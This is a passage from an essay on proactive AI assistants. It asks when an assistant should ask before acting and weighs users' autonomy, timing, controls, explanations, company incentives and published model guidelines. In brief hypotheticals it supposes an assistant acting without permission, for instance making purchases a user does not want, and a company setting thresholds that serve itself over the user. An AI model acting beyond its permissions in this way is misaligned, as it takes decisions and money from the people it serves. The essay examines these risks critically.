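An assistant can't learn V from what people accept. The man may keep every booking and still mind the assistant making them. By the time he sees a booking, he has already lost whatever he would have got from choosing, and if he cancelled, he would lose a good table and have to start again. So he will keep the booking if he wants to eat there, and the records will look the same whether V is 0 or 3.

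Accepted offers have a different problem. They show that he wanted the table, and perhaps that he didn't mind being asked, but not that he would have been happy if the assistant had acted without asking. A company that treats a hundred acceptances as permission to stop asking may be removing what made him comfortable saying yes.

Tang and colleagues also point out that the data show when someone rejects a poor suggestion, but not whether the person needed help when the assistant stayed silent. An assistant trained to maximise acceptance will offer help when people easily say yes, which may not be when they most need it. The researchers recommend treating acceptance, trust and engagement as evidence to interpret, not as goals.

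A company could learn more by letting people choose directly. Once an assistant almost always predicts someone's Friday dinner correctly, it could ask whether they want it to keep checking with them. Mistakes would then matter little, so the people who still wanted to be asked would mostly be those for whom V is greater than the burden of being asked. With people's consent, the company could also run a short version of the year-long study, then ask them how they felt about the way the assistant had made the arrangements.

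To decide well, an assistant would need a good measure of people's sense of autonomy, which doesn't yet seem to exist. Zargham and colleagues note that researchers have validated the standard usability questionnaires only on systems that wait for instructions, and that the questionnaires often don't measure whether people feel they have consented to what a system does. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of how assistants time their interventions, compares general assistants with health apps. Health researchers can randomise when an app sends a prompt and measure the effect on a validated outcome, such as, presumably, whether someone then goes for a walk. General assistants have no agreed outcome of this kind, so there is nothing reliable to train them on.

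### Choosing the moment

The same offer can be welcome or irritating depending on when it comes. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an email before opening their calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, and his assistant, LookOut, timed its offers of help to match. It could also learn an individual user's timing. If the user didn't respond to an offer, it apologised and disappeared.

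Modern assistants have more information to use in this decision. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from how fast a developer is editing, how long they have been idle, what is in their calendar and whether they have just dismissed a suggestion. An complains that current researchers have rediscovered the disruption caused by interruptions only piecemeal, although an earlier generation measured it carefully at a time when assistants could do little.

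The comparison between offering and acting is flawed because it would give the assistant the most freedom when the man is busiest, which is also when he is least likely to notice a mistake. Suppose he is in a meeting, where the burden of a question is 4 instead of 1. If V is zero, acting then beats offering whenever the assistant is more than 80 percent accurate.

The assistant should usually wait until the meeting is over. Tang and colleagues count the chance to learn more and step in later as part of the value of staying silent. An hour's delay makes almost no difference if the restaurant still has plenty of tables, but he may miss his dinner if only one is left. Tang and colleagues also observe that a question isn't informative if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does, although it can still be polite to ask. That politeness may matter more than it sounds if people care about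 being consulted.

Waiting could also help his sense of autonomy, if that depends on his thinking of dinner before the assistant mentions it. An assistant could hold its offer until he mentions food or opens a map. It would anticipate a little less, which might be an acceptable tradeoff.

### Two kinds of 80 percent

An assistant may be 80 percent sure for different reasons. It may have watched the man for years and seen him go to the Vietnamese restaurant four Fridays in five. Or his parents may be visiting for the first time, and the 80 percent is a guess based on other families. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, but asking him is likely to be much more useful in the second, because in the first he may not know what he wants until he gets hungry.

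*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) argues that assistants should consider what they don't know about a user's preferences. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lights without asking if it has repeatedly seen what the user likes in the same situation, but only suggests a change when the situation is new. It could also keep observing, or choose something easy to reverse. The paper proposes this for future assistants and offers no evidence that it would make people feel more autonomous, but it gives a better reason for asking than a fixed percentage does.

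An unsure assistant can also do less. When LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the user the right week and let them pick the day. For the family dinner, the assistant could check which restaurants have a table for four and leave the choice to the man. He wouldn't have to make the phone calls, but he would still make the part of the decision he is most likely to care about.

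### A little control

Letting people change a result may preserve much of what they value, even if they can change it only slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how far they could adjust them made relatively little difference. An assistant might get a similar benefit by letting the man move his booking by half an hour. But a forecast eventually proves right or wrong, unlike a taste in restaurants, and people can be willing to use an algorithm without feeling autonomous.

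*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) cites studies in which people felt more in control because of settings that did nothing. A company could add a slider labelled "How adventurous are you feeling?" that does nothing, and improve its users' sense of autonomy without changing their actual autonomy. Any test of a control should therefore check whether using it changes what the assistant does, as well as how people feel about having it.

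### When explanations help

Companies often promise to explain what their AI does, but the evidence is mixed on whether people feel freer when they know why an assistant suggested something.

In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight invented apps, including a film recommender, a thermostat and a car navigation system. Half saw versions with short reasons for the apps' choices. Participants then rated how much the app let the user make their own decisions and how likely it was to annoy the user by restricting their freedom.

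Across all eight apps, explanations made no clear difference to perceived autonomy or reactance. For the navigation system, they raised perceived autonomy by about half a point on a five-point scale and lowered reactance by about 0.36 points, but for the thermostat they raised reactance by about a quarter of a point.

Sankaran and colleagues suggest that reasons matter more when a recommendation affects what someone does next. That fits the navigation system, but a thermostat also has immediate effects. Another possibility is that a driver who learns that a road is closed can still choose a route, whereas the thermostat has already changed the temperature. Explaining something already done may only remind people that nobody asked them. If so, explanations would work better with an offer than after an action, but the apps differed in too many other ways for the study to show this.

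A more recent experiment found that explanations can reduce the sense of autonomy even when the decision is still open. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) asked 557 students to consider ten business decisions, such as whom to hire, each with a recommendation from an AI. Half got only a brief recommendation, while the others also got six to eight bullet points of reasoning. After each decision, all the students rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision".

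Perceived autonomy averaged 3.73 out of 5 with the detailed reasons and 3.84 without them, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers report tests for six of the ten decisions. All six differences were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. When they later asked the students how autonomous they felt working with AI in general, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

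Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes people feel that the AI has already done the thinking and they only have to approve the result. This is plausible and resembles what happened when the talkative flowerpot made good suggestions in a meeting. They also recommend adapting explanations to people's personalities, because students who scored high on openness seemed to feel more autonomous when given detailed reasons. But that difference was only 0.06 points among 182 students and could easily be due to chance.

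The two studies conflict less than their results suggest. The navigation system gave the driver a fact to use, while the bullet points were arguments for one answer. If the assistant tells the man that the place is closing early tonight, he can use that to decide, but eight reasons to eat there give him a case to argue against. Neither study tested this difference directly, and in both, participants imagined the decisions or watched someone else make them. For now, it seems safest to give a short reason and provide more on request.

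### Watching without speaking

Many assistants offer a single setting for how proactive they should be. Khan and colleagues argue that this setting combines separate preferences. Someone may be happy for an assistant to watch their screen but not to interrupt them, or may welcome help finding a button but not interpreting what they see.

A browser extension called SpotMe gives users three sets of controls. Users decide whether it may see the screen, hear their speech or follow their clicks. They also decide whether it stays silent, asks before helping or helps directly, and what kinds of help it may give, such as correcting a number they have misread or suggesting what to look at next.

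Sixteen people tried SpotMe while exploring public data on fatal police use of force in the US. Some left every sensor on but restricted the program to asking or staying silent. The researchers conclude that people see letting a program watch as separate from letting it take part. However, participants were using the researchers' computer by remote control, so SpotMe couldn't see their own files or messages. They might have been much less relaxed about a program that could.

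SpotMe could also show users some of the times it had considered helping and decided not to, with its reasons, so they could tell that it was still following and could disagree with its decision. Assistants such as Duet could do something similar, because a user who gets no message about an email can't tell whether the program judged it unimportant or never saw it. A weekly list of what the program had decided not to mention would let the user correct it, though reading the list would use up some of the time the program had saved.

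Seeing what SpotMe had detected led some participants to change how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that it could track them better. Khan and colleagues call this "legibility work". A person who arranges their work so that an assistant can predict it gives up some freedom in how they do it, probably without thinking of it that way, though this may be no worse than speaking clearly on a bad phone line.

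### Should the assistant learn when to ask?

Few people will go through dozens of settings, so assistants may have to learn some of them. Xuan and colleagues first trained an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, each with a week of activities and preferences about when the assistant should speak, how much it should do alone and how it should phrase things. The assistant then adapted to each real user based on their feedback, which stayed on their device.

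In a study of 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. These results are encouraging for personalising timing and tone. But the ratings don't measure autonomy, and people can grow more comfortable with an assistant while it takes over more of their decisions.

Wrong guesses about some preferences also do more harm than wrong guesses about others. If an assistant wrongly concludes that someone likes short answers, the harm is small, but if it wrongly concludes that they no longer want it to ask before spending money, it could make purchases they don't want. The stricter approach of Tang and colleagues suits the second kind of preference better. An assistant could learn by itself to ask less often at dinner time or to be more restrained, but it should need explicit permission before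 it does more on its own.

Another approach would be to reward an assistant for keeping the user's options open. It might prefer a refundable ticket to a slightly cheaper one, or hold a table without paying a deposit. This would make it cautious even when it didn't know what the user wanted. But it is hard to decide which options count. An assistant that tried to leave as many as possible open would be reluctant to book anything, and would show someone forty detergents rather than narrow the choice. Like an "undo" button, this approach also wouldn't protect V.

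### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI already instructed models to limit side effects, stay within bounds and give people the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The current version, which OpenAI introduced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes human agency one of its five core values.

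According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". That ability is closer to actual autonomy than to a sense of autonomy. The update also explains how a model should use memories and past conversations to infer what people want, which is most of what anticipation involves.

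These two aims can conflict. Suppose a dot is 97 percent sure that the man wants the last table, he hasn't replied to its message, and the restaurant will give the table away in ten minutes. Booking helps him get what he intends, while waiting leaves the choice to him but may lose him the table. "Strengthening people's ability to choose" doesn't settle whether the dot should book. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the new version in general, that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Mowshowitz considers the new version close to the old one in practice.

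Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, relies more on judgment than on rules. When Anthropic announced the current version in January 2026, it acknowledged that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argued that they can work badly in unforeseen situations. The constitution keeps a few absolute rules for especially high-stakes behaviour.

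There is a good case for an assistant that anticipates wishes to use both judgment and rules. Judgment is better for deciding whether to mention a cheaper television, where a rule would be clumsy. But spending someone's money calls for a rule, because part of the value of a permission is knowing in advance what the assistant will do. A user can't relax if the assistant is only usually right about when to ask first.

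The products are stricter than the general principles. Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and people can choose what a dot may do without asking. These settings are more practical than the thresholds LookOut's users could set, since few people know whether they want a program to act at 90 or 95 percent confidence. But the settings mostly cover actions, and nobody could approve every small decision about what to look up, rank first or leave out. For those decisions, users can probably expect at most a record they can inspect afterwards.

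### The company's version of the sum

These thresholds assume that whoever sets them counts the user's losses in full, but a company also has its own losses to consider. Suppose it loses 1 each time the assistant asks a question, because some users find questions tiresome and leave. When a booking is wrong, the man loses 20 but the company loses only 5, in complaints and refunds. The company loses nothing when he misses out on a choice, because he doesn't complain about a dinner he enjoyed. It does best if the assistant acts whenever it is more than 80 percent accurate. If V is 0.5, the man does best if the assistant acts only above 97.5 percent. When the assistant acts with an accuracy between those two figures, the company gains and he loses. A commission on each booking would widen the gap.

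Companies can also gain from having an assistant ask too often. A notification costs them almost nothing and may bring someone back to the app, so they can benefit even from offers that are hardly ever useful. Asking too often is the opposite problem from acting without permission, but both leave the user worse off.

OpenAI has committed to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. If the company keeps this commitment, it rules out the crudest version of the problem. OpenAI still has to decide how to measure benefit, and if it relies on which suggestions people accept, it will leave out V.

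Companies have some reason to be careful. Xuan and colleagues note that people who have repeated bad experiences with proactive features ignore them or turn them off. But those experiences are mainly mistakes and interruptions, which should become rarer as assistants improve. If an assistant picks exactly the restaurant a man would have chosen, the company gets no sign that he would have liked to choose it himself.
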